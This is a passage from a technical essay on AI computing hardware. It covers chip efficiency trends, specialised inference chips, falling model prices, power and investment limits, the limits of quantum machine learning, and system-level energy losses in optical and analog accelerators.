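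The gains from using fewer bits per number have almost run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and gave roughly an eightfold speedup, and only two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The 49 percent trend doesn't depend much on these gains, though, because the score is speed multiplied by bits, which stays the same when a chip doubles its speed by halving the bits per number.

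Faster memory has mattered more for text. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips right beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a bandwidth of 1.9 TB per second for Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and 3.35 TB per second for the H100. The B200, released in 2024, reaches 8 TB per second, about four times the A100's figure. Sevilla estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and their total arithmetic speed by a factor of 3.4, so memory has recently been catching up. The supply is fragile because three companies make most of this memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025.

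Designers have also linked more chips into one machine. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 B200 GPUs, with 13.4 TB of memory and a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. That is too large for a single B200, but a rack can read all of it in 0.9 milliseconds. Sevilla estimates that a rack running this model could produce about 400,000 tokens per second, given prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, and would need around 870 simultaneous users to be fully used.

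Electrical cables carry very fast signals only a short distance, so larger machines will need more optical links like Lightmatter's. AMD bought the photonics company Enosemi to develop co-packaged optics, which put the optical link inside the chip's package (AMD, 2025).

Software gets more out of the same chips. While a GPU waits for weights to arrive from memory, its idle arithmetic units can start on other users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. If three guesses are right, the GPU has read the large model's weights once for those tokens instead of three times. Sevilla puts the gain in total throughput at 1.6 to 2 times. Both techniques reduce the waste that in-memory computing aims to remove, and they work on hardware that operators already own.

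### Chips that only run models

Some conventional chips give up flexibility for speed. The American company Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Its CS-3 has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second, over 6,000 times the H100's. Groq's much smaller chips also keep a model's weights in on-chip memory. SambaNova, another American company, makes chips whose internal data paths can change to suit the model.

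Golden and colleagues compared these machines with GPUs. When running Llama 3.1 8B for a few users, Cerebras took 23 percent of the H100's time per token, Groq 30 percent and SambaNova 49 percent. Cerebras was therefore only roughly four times as fast as the H100, despite having 6,000 times the bandwidth. The H100 was two product generations behind by the time the results appeared, although Nvidia's newer chips use the same kind of memory.

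The advantage depends on serving few people. When Golden and colleagues modeled a 70-billion-parameter Llama with long prompts, Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy use for small groups of users, but GPUs, TPUs and SambaNova's chips were better for larger groups. Groq looked competitive at writing replies only when the researchers left out the time its many chips spend exchanging data.

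Another problem is that the CS-3 draws 80 percent of its maximum rated power when idle, compared with 20 percent for the GPUs. It has to be busy about a third of the time just to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

Software was the biggest obstacle. PyTorch, the standard AI toolkit, has more than 3,000 operations, and Groq's hardware supported a few hundred. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand worked. Cerebras and SambaNova were easier to program, but each required its own version of PyTorch. Most customers can avoid these difficulties by renting the machines through an online service, but a laboratory testing its own new designs can't.

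OpenAI has designed a less extreme chip for its own use. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models:

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt at peak | Time per request, Jalapeño | Time per request, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
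| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño did 54 to 104 times as much work per watt at the fastest speed the Nvidia systems could reach. Like IBM's 72.7-fold claim for NorthPole, this figure compares a new chip with GPUs at their least efficient setting. The table's figures are more useful, though they divide output by the chips' rated power and leave out the rest of the system. A GB300 has twice Jalapeño's power rating, so each Jalapeño produced about 17 percent less than a GB300 on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI didn't publish Jalapeño's cost.

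A gain of 1.5 to 1.9 times is small compared with those claimed for optical or thermodynamic hardware, but OpenAI measured it on working chips, with models of up to a trillion parameters, and planned to start using the chips by the end of 2026. Jalapeño remains programmable, although each new family of models needs new low-level code. OpenAI's coding agents helped get three more models running at high performance within two months, and the company says AI also helped its engineers finish the chip's design in nine months. If AI makes it quicker to design specialised chips and write their software, some of the problems that Golden and colleagues met may become easier to solve, though designers of unconventional hardware could use the same help.

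Taalas, a Canadian start-up, gives up nearly all flexibility by building one model's weights into a chip's circuits. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, according to company figures in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 0.6 seconds. The weights have only 3 or 6 bits each, according to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026). The model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. Customers can't replace the model, but they can adjust its behaviour with small adapters.

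AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. That seems sensible, because GPUs can run new models while chips with a model wired in handle the models that many people will use for years. Taalas's approach also achieves much of what analog in-memory computing promises with ordinary digital transistors, because the weights never move.

### How much of the fall in prices comes from chips

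The price of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest prices on offer for many models between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × score + c × time

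where the score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient c shows how quickly the price falls for models with equal scores. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price fell 5.3 times a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 times a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7 times a year on a software engineering test, but with only 13 data points the 90 percent interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

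These rates are lower than the 10- to 1,000-fold annual fall in the price per token that an earlier analysis found, partly because newer models generate more tokens for each answer. The fall in the price per token therefore overstates the saving per answer.

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three factors. They assume that open-weight models sell at close to cost, because any company can offer them, so if prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference reflects competition. They divide what is left by an estimate of hardware progress, and attribute the remainder to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. The three factors multiply to give the total:

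| Yearly price reduction | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware factor of 1.43 is debatable. It assumes that costs fall by 30 percent a year, but the underlying estimate was that performance per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, which would make the factor 1.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 1.3 for the same split. The choice barely changes the conclusion, since the algorithms factor is about 3.6 with 1.3 and 3.1 with Epoch AI's newer 1.49. The price data are a bigger source of uncertainty. The 90 percent interval for algorithms on the science questions is 1.5 to 6.8, and when Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that weren't the best value, the price decline almost disappeared.

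If the split is roughly right, it complicates the argument for conventional chips. Models have become much cheaper without any new kind of hardware, but better chips account for only a small part of the drop. Some of the software gains would carry over to other machines. A smaller model that performs as well as a larger one needs less computation on an optical processor, just as it does on a GPU. Other software gains suit GPU clusters in particular, such as those from mixture-of-experts designs, which need thousands of users to run efficiently.

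Falling prices especially hurt chips with a model wired in. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the HC1's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, one-thirteenth of what Cerebras was charging for the same model. When the price of equal performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a 13-fold saving equals 13 to 19 months of ordinary progress. To keep its advantage, Taalas would have to release chips with newer models at least that often.

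Despite these savings, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per answer. Cheaper computation from any hardware therefore makes models more capable as well as cheaper to run.

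### Power, transistors and money

Sceptics reply that this growth depends on more electricity and smaller transistors, and that both will run short. Chips do more work per watt every year, but not enough to offset the growing number of them. Epoch AI says energy efficiency improves by about 40 percent a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29 percent. Its comparison of the B200 with the A100 shows a threefold gain in four years, or 32 percent a year. Epoch AI also reports that the largest AI supercomputers have become 2.5 times faster each year, while their power needs have doubled annually. This roughly fits an efficiency gain of 30 percent a year, since 2.5 divided by 1.3 is 1.9.

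The largest data centres now approach one gigawatt. If their power needs kept doubling, a single site would need 16 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the AI chips it tracks, sold over several years, together needed just over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

At least the next increase in scale is under way. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would continue the growth at about 2.2 times a year. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies can respond fairly quickly if they can get the power. Epoch AI thinks the main trends can continue through 2030.

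The limit on transistors is harder to judge from past data. Denser transistors were one of three main sources of recent progress, along with better chip designs and shorter number formats, and shortening the formats further would bring little more improvement. Designs that depend on large on-chip memories, such as Cerebras's and Groq's, face a more immediate problem because those memories' cells have almost stopped shrinking. Yet the Blackwell generation kept up with the long-run trend in performance per dollar, so chips sold up to the end of 2025 showed no sign of a general slowdown.

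Money may become the tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their spending has quadrupled in the three years since GPT-4 came out, growing about 1.6 times a year. Combined with the 49 percent gain in price-performance, that would increase computing power about 2.4 times a year, which is very close to the measured growth in computing power sold. The projected spending for 2027 is only about 1.3 times that for 2026, which would slow the growth in computing power to about 1.9 times a year unless AI chips took a larger share of the money.

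Leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computation is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. But their shares can't rise forever, and their training runs can't keep getting longer. The record therefore supports continued rapid growth on conventional chips more strongly than another five years of growth at 5 times a year. If electricity turns out to be the scarce resource, data-centre owners will care most about computation per watt, and a device that actually used a tenth of the power would be worth more to them than you would expect from its price per operation.

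## Do quantum speedups apply to text, images and code?

If progress in conventional chips slows, quantum computers will benefit only on tasks where they offer a speedup. Their largest known speedups are in breaking encryption, simulating physics, and solving problems that researchers constructed to suit them. A useful quantum model of text, images or code would have to load ordinary data efficiently, exploit structure in that data, learn at a large scale, and save enough steps to make up for its slow operations.

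### Getting data in and answers out

A quantum algorithm that learns from ordinary data must first turn the data into amplitudes. Since n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, 40 qubits can encode a trillion numbers. But setting a trillion unrelated amplitudes takes on the order of a trillion gates, as Zhang, Rattew and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Bits to Qubits*, a review of data loading. Extra qubits let many of these gates run at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of gates.

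Many proposed algorithms assume a QRAM, a memory that holds ordinary data but accepts many addresses at once. One query does the following:

|i⟩|0⟩ → |i⟩|x_i⟩

where i is an address and x_i is the value stored there. If the address is a superposition of every i, the result is a superposition of all the values, each paired with its address.

Ordinary memory finds a value by following a path through a tree of switches. With a trillion entries, the path has about 40 switches, and the others can stay idle. A QRAM's control hardware has to operate all the switches for every query, because the query may be a superposition of every address, and checking which ones it includes would be a measurement that destroys the superposition. In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) conclude that the total work per query will probably always grow at least in proportion to the size of the memory, even if it happens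 in parallel and finishes quickly.

Their main objection is that the same hardware could also do conventional computing. Error-corrected qubits need conventional processors to find and fix errors, so a QRAM with a trillion cells might need about a trillion small processors. Those processors could run an ordinary parallel algorithm on the same data. Jaques and Rattew prove that for a general class of linear algebra tasks, this removes most of the quantum advantage. Zhang and colleagues expect the same for any algorithm that mainly multiplies large, unstructured matrices and vectors held in such a memory, as a language model would.

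Loading a prompt into a quantum computer would be easy because prompts are short, but loading the model's weights would be slow. If the computer needed just one gate for each of 70 billion weights and ran 100,000 gates per second, one after another, a single pass through the weights would take about eight days.

Supporters of QRAM hope to build a passive version, which a query would pass through without outside control, much as light passes through a lens. The best-known design, the bucket brigade, tolerates faults unusually well because switches far from the root of its tree are each involved in only a small share of the superposition. But standard error correction would bring back the processors that a passive memory is meant to avoid. Without it, engineers would have to connect a noisy memory to an error-corrected computer. Zhang and colleagues think the most promising way to do this is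 a 2025 protocol that rewrites the memory's contents after each attempt. The quantum resources it needs grow slowly with the size of the memory, but the conventional computing it needs still grows almost in proportion. Jaques and Rattew think the designs they reviewed are unlikely to produce a passive QRAM that needs few resources, although they consider smaller circuit-based versions already useful in algorithms for chemistry.

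*Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) offers a more modest reply, which is that each memory cell might use so little energy compared with the error-corrected processor that the total hardly matters at practical sizes. Ordinary computer memory is a precedent, since its cells need constant refreshing and people still treat a lookup as using few resources. Zhang and colleagues call this one of the most feasible routes to an advantage that depends on QRAM. Whether it works depends on the energy use of large devices, which nobody can measure yet.

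The streaming method of Zhao and colleagues needs no QRAM, because it builds each query from samples as they arrive. That saves memory, but the computer still has to load every sample, which takes up most of the running time. At 100,000 samples per second, one pass through 15 trillion items, the number of tokens in Llama 3's training data, would take almost five years. The method needs many samples per item, so the real time would be longer. Zhao and colleagues note that most of the operations can happen in any order, so a larger machine might do many of them at once.

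Reading out the result is easier for generative models than for most quantum algorithms. A measurement gives only one string of bits, so an algorithm that has to report a long list of numbers must run many times. A quantum model that produces the whole output needs only one run, because the measured string is the finished sample. But when a quantum circuit is one part of a conventional network, the network needs the numbers themselves, so the circuit must again run many times, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. The quantum adapter in Llama, for example, ran each circuit 8,192 times to estimate four numbers to within about 1 percent.

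### What the Aaronson–Ambainis proof rules out

Shor's algorithm, which could break common forms of encryption, works because the problem it solves contains a repeating pattern. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would explain why such speedups need this kind of structure. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

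The result concerns how many times a computer must read its input, a string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each read over many positions in superposition. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. To imitate the quantum computer, an ordinary one has to estimate this polynomial without reading much of the input.

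This is easy when a few bits matter much more than the rest. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

p = 0.1 + 0.5 × x4 + 0.2 × x1 × x2 + 0.1 × x3

Flipping x4 always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x3 is 0.01. Flipping x1 changes p by 0.2, but only when x2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02. A computer can determine from x4 alone whether p lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9.

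Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that there is always an influential bit unless the polynomial is nearly constant. In the form that Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) give in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, every polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance. The length of the input doesn't matter. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one as follows:

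1. Find the bit with the most influence and read it.
2. Put its value into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in the remaining bits.
3. Repeat until no remaining bit has much influence.
4. The polynomial is now almost constant, so its value is close to the quantum computer's probability of answering yes.

The method works on all but a small fraction of inputs, and for a given accuracy, the number of reads it needs grows only as a power of T. A quantum computer therefore can't save exponentially many reads on yes-or-no questions about random strings, which almost never contain a useful pattern.

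In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) argues that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted, although some commentators took it as the end of quantum advantage. Shor's algorithm is unaffected because its input has a pattern, and simulations of molecules generally don't depend on reading an input in this way. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no questions. Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speedups are possible even on random inputs when the task is to find a solution. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits reads, not total computing time, and finding the most influential bit could itself take a lot of computation.

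Text, images and code are far from random, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum advantage on them, but it gives no reason to expect one. Natural data have structure, such as grammar and the outlines of objects, but conventional networks already learn it well, and nobody has identified a counterpart to the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits. Reading the input fewer times would also help a chatbot little, because it can easily read its whole prompt and most of its computation goes into applying the weights.

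Researchers at Xanadu, a Canadian quantum computing company, have tried to match a quantum model to the structure of its data. *Spectral Born machines* (Huang, Maxwell and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built around the quantum Fourier transform, the operation Shor's algorithm uses to find a repeating pattern. The generator is designed to favour distributions in which neighbouring numbers have similar probabilities. On artificial data with this property, it needed far fewer parameters than quantum models not designed this way.

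Pixel brightness has the same property, since levels 127 and 128 look almost identical. Token numbers lack it because token 5,000 may have nothing to do with token 5,001. The Xanadu team also offers a training method for unordered categories, which would suit tokens better. But conventional models can exploit smoothness too, so matching a quantum circuit to its data isn't enough to show an advantage.

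### Why large quantum circuits are hard to train

Conventional training computes the corrections for every weight in a single backward pass. A common method for quantum circuits runs two variants of the circuit for each adjustable angle, one with the angle shifted up and one with it shifted down. A circuit with a million angles therefore needs two million variants per training step. If each variant takes 1,000 measurements and the hardware makes 100,000 per second, one step takes 5.6 hours.

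Larger circuits also tend to give a weaker training signal. On a barren plateau, the loss is nearly the same for almost every setting of the angles, so it gives little indication of how to adjust them. *IQP Born Machines under Data-dependent and Agnostic Initialization Strategies* (Lerch, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) defines a barren plateau as a loss whose variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

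Suppose the variance is 2^−n for n qubits. With 50 qubits, the loss at two random settings typically differs by about 2^−25, or 3 × 10^−8. The error of an estimate falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting this difference takes about 2^50, or 10^15, measurements. At 100,000 per second, they would take around 360 years.

One cause is the size of the space of possible states, since a flexible circuit with random angles produces an almost random state. Designers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit. But in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) found that for many commonly used designs, this restriction also confines the problem to a small part of the space, which an ordinary computer can simulate. In some cases, the ordinary computer first needs data from a quantum computer.

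This evidence comes from examining designs case by case, so some other circuit might still be both trainable and hard to simulate. The evidence is also consistent with Quantinuum's plan to use a quantum computer to generate training data, since Cerezo and colleagues think data collection is the step that may still need one.

Herbst, Brandić and Pérez-Salinas (2025), in *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness*, found a similar conflict in generative models. The usual proofs that ordinary computers can't imitate a quantum circuit apply to circuits of n qubits that spread their output almost evenly over all 2^n strings. With 50 qubits, each string has a probability of about 10^−15, so a million samples would probably contain no repeats. Samples from two such circuits can look equally random even if the circuits have different probabilities. Herbst and colleagues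 prove that common measures of this difference shrink exponentially with the number of qubits, so on average these models can't be trained. Models that produce only a small number of different strings are trainable, but an ordinary computer could in principle store those strings and sample from them.

Natural images lie between these extremes. Almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so photographs are a tiny share of possible images, but there are still far too many to list. The results of Herbst and colleagues therefore don't rule out a quantum advantage for images, though they do mean that proofs about random circuits are poor evidence for one. Herbst and colleagues conclude that generative models may still have a quantum advantage, but only from something other than widely spread outputs.

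The best answer from supporters of quantum models is to train on conventional chips and use a quantum computer only to draw samples. Many of these models use instantaneous quantum polynomial-time (IQP) circuits. Researchers believe that ordinary computers can't efficiently sample from such circuits in general, yet they can efficiently estimate correlations among the output bits. Training uses a loss of the form

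L = Σ w_A × (z_A − t_A)²

A is a group of bits, and w_A sets how much that group counts. z_A is the correlation among those bits in the circuit's output, and t_A is the same correlation in the training data. For a pair of bits, the correlation is the probability that they are equal minus the probability that they differ. A conventional computer adjusts the angles until the correlations match. The training data never enter the quantum computer, so this method also avoids the loading problem.

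Training still depends on the circuit's starting angles. Lerch and colleagues prove that IQP circuits with connections between every pair of qubits have a barren plateau when all the angles start at random. Starting close to well-chosen angles avoids the plateau. In simulations with 150 qubits and genomic data, starting angles based on the data generally led to faster training.

Huang, Maxwell and colleagues used a similar approach to train a 190-qubit model with over a million parameters on sequences of ribosomal RNA, each 93 letters long. The model accurately reproduced correlations among small groups of letters and didn't appear to overfit, even though it had little training data. But the team couldn't draw samples from it, so the experiment didn't show whether it generates realistic sequences.

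Correlations among small groups of bits can also fail to reveal important rules. Suppose a dataset contains 000, 011, 101 and 110 in equal numbers. Each bit is 1 half the time, and each pair of bits is equal half the time, just as in random data. Only the correlation among all three bits reveals that the number of 1s is always even. Computer code has rules of this sort, since whether a closing bracket is correct can depend on every bracket before it. A loss can give large groups more weight, but that makes it more prone to barren plateaus.

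Herbst and colleagues warn that when training succeeds, the proofs that ordinary computers can't sample from the model become much weaker, because those proofs concern typical circuits and a trained circuit isn't typical. Inajetovic, Pappa and Wallden (2026) also note in *Verifiable Sampling for Delegated Generative Quantum Machine Learning* that some models trained on conventional computers behave differently when they run on quantum ones. Both concerns would be easier to assess if someone ran a large trained model on a quantum computer and compared its output with a good conventional generator's.

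### How long a quadratic speedup takes to pay off

With an exponential speedup, the slowness of quantum operations would hardly matter on large problems. But for a search through many possibilities with no pattern to guide it, the best quantum method gives only a quadratic speedup, which reduces N steps to about √N.

Quantum search could help with writing code, because a computer can test whether a program works. It could find a working program among N candidates with about √N checks. But the quantum computer would have to run the tests, and perhaps the model that writes the programs, in superposition. Language models also narrow the search, which leaves less to gain. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a quantum search would replace 100 attempts with about 10, but each would be far slower.

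The size of problem at which a quadratic speedup starts to help depends on the speed of both machines. If conventional hardware does c operations per second and a quantum computer does q, they finish together when

N / c = √N / q

which happens after c / q² seconds. Suppose the conventional machine is one chip doing 10^15 operations per second, about the 16-bit peak of an H100, and a future error-corrected quantum computer does 10^5 logical operations per second. They break even after 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, on a problem with 10^20 steps. The conventional chip finishes anything smaller first. Against 10,000 chips, the break-even time is 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.

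The break-even times depend heavily on these assumed rates. A quantum computer ten times faster would break even 100 times sooner, after 17 minutes against one chip and 116 days against 10,000. But the calculation favours the quantum computer by treating one logical operation as equal to one floating-point operation. If each step took 100 logical operations, a low figure for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, the break-even time against one chip would rise from 28 hours to 32 years.

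A slightly better speedup changes the picture completely:

| Steps the quantum computer needs | Break-even against one chip | Break-even against 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| N^(1/2), quadratic | 28 hours | 32 years |
| N^(1/3), cubic | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| N^(1/4), quartic | 0.02 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The strongest reply on speed is that some quantum algorithms for data analysis may offer more than a quadratic speedup. Several once seemed exponentially faster than any conventional algorithm, but researchers then found conventional algorithms that almost closed many of these gaps when given comparable access to the data. Zhang and colleagues note that better-than-quadratic speedups often survive this comparison. However, the quantum algorithms usually assume efficient access to large datasets, so the speedups depend on solving the QRAM problem.

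A quantum-assisted model would largely settle the argument if it beat the best conventional model of equal cost on a standard language or image task, such as predicting unseen text. The cost would have to include training, error correction and the conventional computers that control the qubits, and the task would have to use ordinary data rather than the output of a quantum circuit. If an ordinary chip could simulate the quantum part cheaply, the simulated version would count as a conventional competitor. The quantum adapter in Llama would fail this last test because ordinary chips can simulate it.

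## Do laboratory energy savings survive in a complete system?

Optical, analog and thermodynamic chips can be useful just by doing familiar work with less energy, without the kind of speedup that quantum computers need. Their developers claim energy savings of ten to many thousand times, but most of those figures cover a single component or operation. A data-centre owner pays to power the whole machine, including its memory, converters, cables and fans, and the saving for the whole machine is usually much smaller.

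### How a hundredfold gain becomes a 2.5-fold one

Suppose that an operation takes a fraction f of a machine's energy, and that a new device does it with s times less. The rest of the machine still uses 1 − f, so the total energy falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about speed in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. If 60 percent of a machine's energy goes to multiplying matrices and a new chip makes multiplication 100 times more efficient, the machine uses 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the original energy, or about 2.5 times less. A chip that used no energy to multiply would hardly do better, because the other 40 percent would remain.

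| Share of energy the device affects | Device 10× better | Device 100× better | Device 1,000× better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× |

The new chip's converters, lasers and calibration also use energy. If they use 10 percent of the original total, the 2.5-fold saving falls to 2-fold, and at 60 percent the saving disappears.

Memory's share of the power depends on what a language model is doing. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a processor that draws 792 watts, not counting its memory. The memory takes at most 6 percent of the total power when the language model reads long prompts and 33 percent when it writes replies. On those figures, a memory that used no energy would make writing replies only 1.5 times more efficient. The memory's true share may be higher, because 792 watts is an upper limit and the processor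 spends much of its time waiting for data.

The parts of a machine also affect one another, which the simple formula ignores. The same paper proposes standing memory chips on edge on top of the processor. This barely reduces the memory's own energy, from 44.7 to 43.9 millijoules per token, but total energy falls by 13 percent, mostly because faster memory lets the processor finish sooner.

*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) predicts that the energy savings of analog in-memory chips will carry over well to a complete system when a model reads prompts, because that work is mostly arithmetic. The savings are proportionally smaller when the model writes, because more of the energy goes to moving weights and other data. The paper adds that AI agents read long inputs and that operators now serve many users at once, and both trends increase the share of energy that goes to arithmetic. This strengthens the case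 for analog chips, though it also makes GPUs more efficient.

### What the rest of the machine uses

*An Analog and Digital Hybrid Attention Accelerator for Transformers* (Moradifirouzabadi, Dodla and Kang, 2024) reports measured efficiency for both an analog component and the complete chip that contains it. The analog component roughly estimates which tokens matter and discards the rest, about 75 percent, and a digital processor then handles the remaining tokens precisely. The analog component peaked at 14.8 trillion operations per second per watt, while the complete chip reached 1.65, almost 90 percent less. Neither figure includes the power used by the rest of a server.

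Converters between digital and analog signals are a common cause of such losses. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, use a standard formula for their power:

power = constant × 2^bits × conversions per second

Each extra bit of precision doubles the energy per conversion, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. In simulations of three kinds of optical processor, Zhu and colleagues found that the converters and the modulators that put signals onto light generally used more energy than either the lasers or data movement.

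The laser can account for very little of an optical system's power. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) projects that an optical classifier would use 8.96 watts in total, with 0.3 percent going to the laser and 0.6 percent to the 4-bit input converters. Nearly all the rest goes to the mirror array, the modulators and the electronics that read the detectors. But laser power rises quickly when light has to cross many components. If each component passes 80 percent of the light, ten in a row pass about 11 percent, so the laser must be nine times as bright. Twenty in a row require 87 times the brightness. This can limit the benefit of larger optical grids, which do more multiplications per conversion but can also lose more light.

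Memory can become the main use of energy in an optical system once the optics improve. *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) modelled Albireo, another group's optical accelerator for neural networks. The model matched the published energy figures with an average error of 0.4 percent, but those figures left out the main memory that supplies the chip. With cautious assumptions about future optical parts, adding the memory made little difference. With optimistic assumptions, memory used 75 percent of the energy, so eliminating the accelerator's own energy use would have cut the total by only a quarter.

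Andrulis and colleagues then processed several inputs at once and kept intermediate results on the chip, which cut total energy by 67 percent. Both are common techniques that GPUs also use. Albireo's task also required less memory traffic than generating text, because an image-recognition network reuses many of its weights across the image, while a language model serving one user applies each weight once per token.

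Attention is also difficult for many optical processors because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text, and these processors work best with fixed weights. Each time the matrix changes, an ordinary processor must calculate new settings for a mesh of interferometers. Zhu and colleagues put this at about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12-by-12 matrix, long enough for a 5-gigahertz optical core to run 7.5 million cycles. Processors that represent numbers by brightness can handle negative values by splitting each number into a positive and a negative part, but this turns one multiplication into as many as four.

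Correcting noise also takes energy. The simplest method is to repeat a calculation and average the results. Random error falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. Four extra bits take 256 times as many, which would more than cancel a hundredfold energy advantage. IBM's simulations of analog chips suggest that retraining a model to tolerate noise is a better remedy, but some devices also need regular recalibration. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, lists calibration and converters among the overheads that can offset analog savings, and adds that if only part of a model fits on the analog arrays, the digital remainder can still dominate energy use.

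NorthPole used far more energy per token in a rack than in IBM's test of the cards alone, partly because large models need many devices, and these need links and servers. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an improvement to one component may disappear or become much more valuable once engineers assess the whole rack. For example, faster optical links could keep expensive processors busy more of the time.

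Supporters of optical computing reasonably reply that designers can plan for these overheads from the start. Zhu and colleagues simulated a design that puts both matrices onto fast modulators and reuses each converted value many times. It was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, even with converters, lasers and memory included. *SKYLIGHT* (2026) predicts 23.7 trillion operations per second per watt for another optical design, counting converters and assuming that only 20 percent of the laser's electricity becomes light. An H100 reaches about 2.8 at its 8-bit peak. These results are simulated, but they show that conversion overheads don't rule out an advantage.

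### How comparisons mislead

A GPU serving one person wastes most of its energy. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, describes the energy per token of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs with a simple formula:

energy per token = m + k / b

Here b is the number of requests the GPU handles at once, k is roughly the energy for reading the weights, which all requests share, and m is the energy each request adds. If k is 10 joules and m is 0.1, each token takes 10.1 joules when the GPU handles one request and 0.2 joules when it handles 100. A new chip that used 0.1 joules per token would be 101 times as efficient as the GPU handling one request, but only twice as efficient as the GPU handling 100.

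Comparing against a lightly loaded GPU is sometimes fair. Serving more people at once makes each of them wait longer, so someone who needs very fast replies can't share a GPU with 100 others. But a developer who quotes the advantage at only one speed can mislead readers into thinking it holds at every speed, as with IBM's headline figure for NorthPole.

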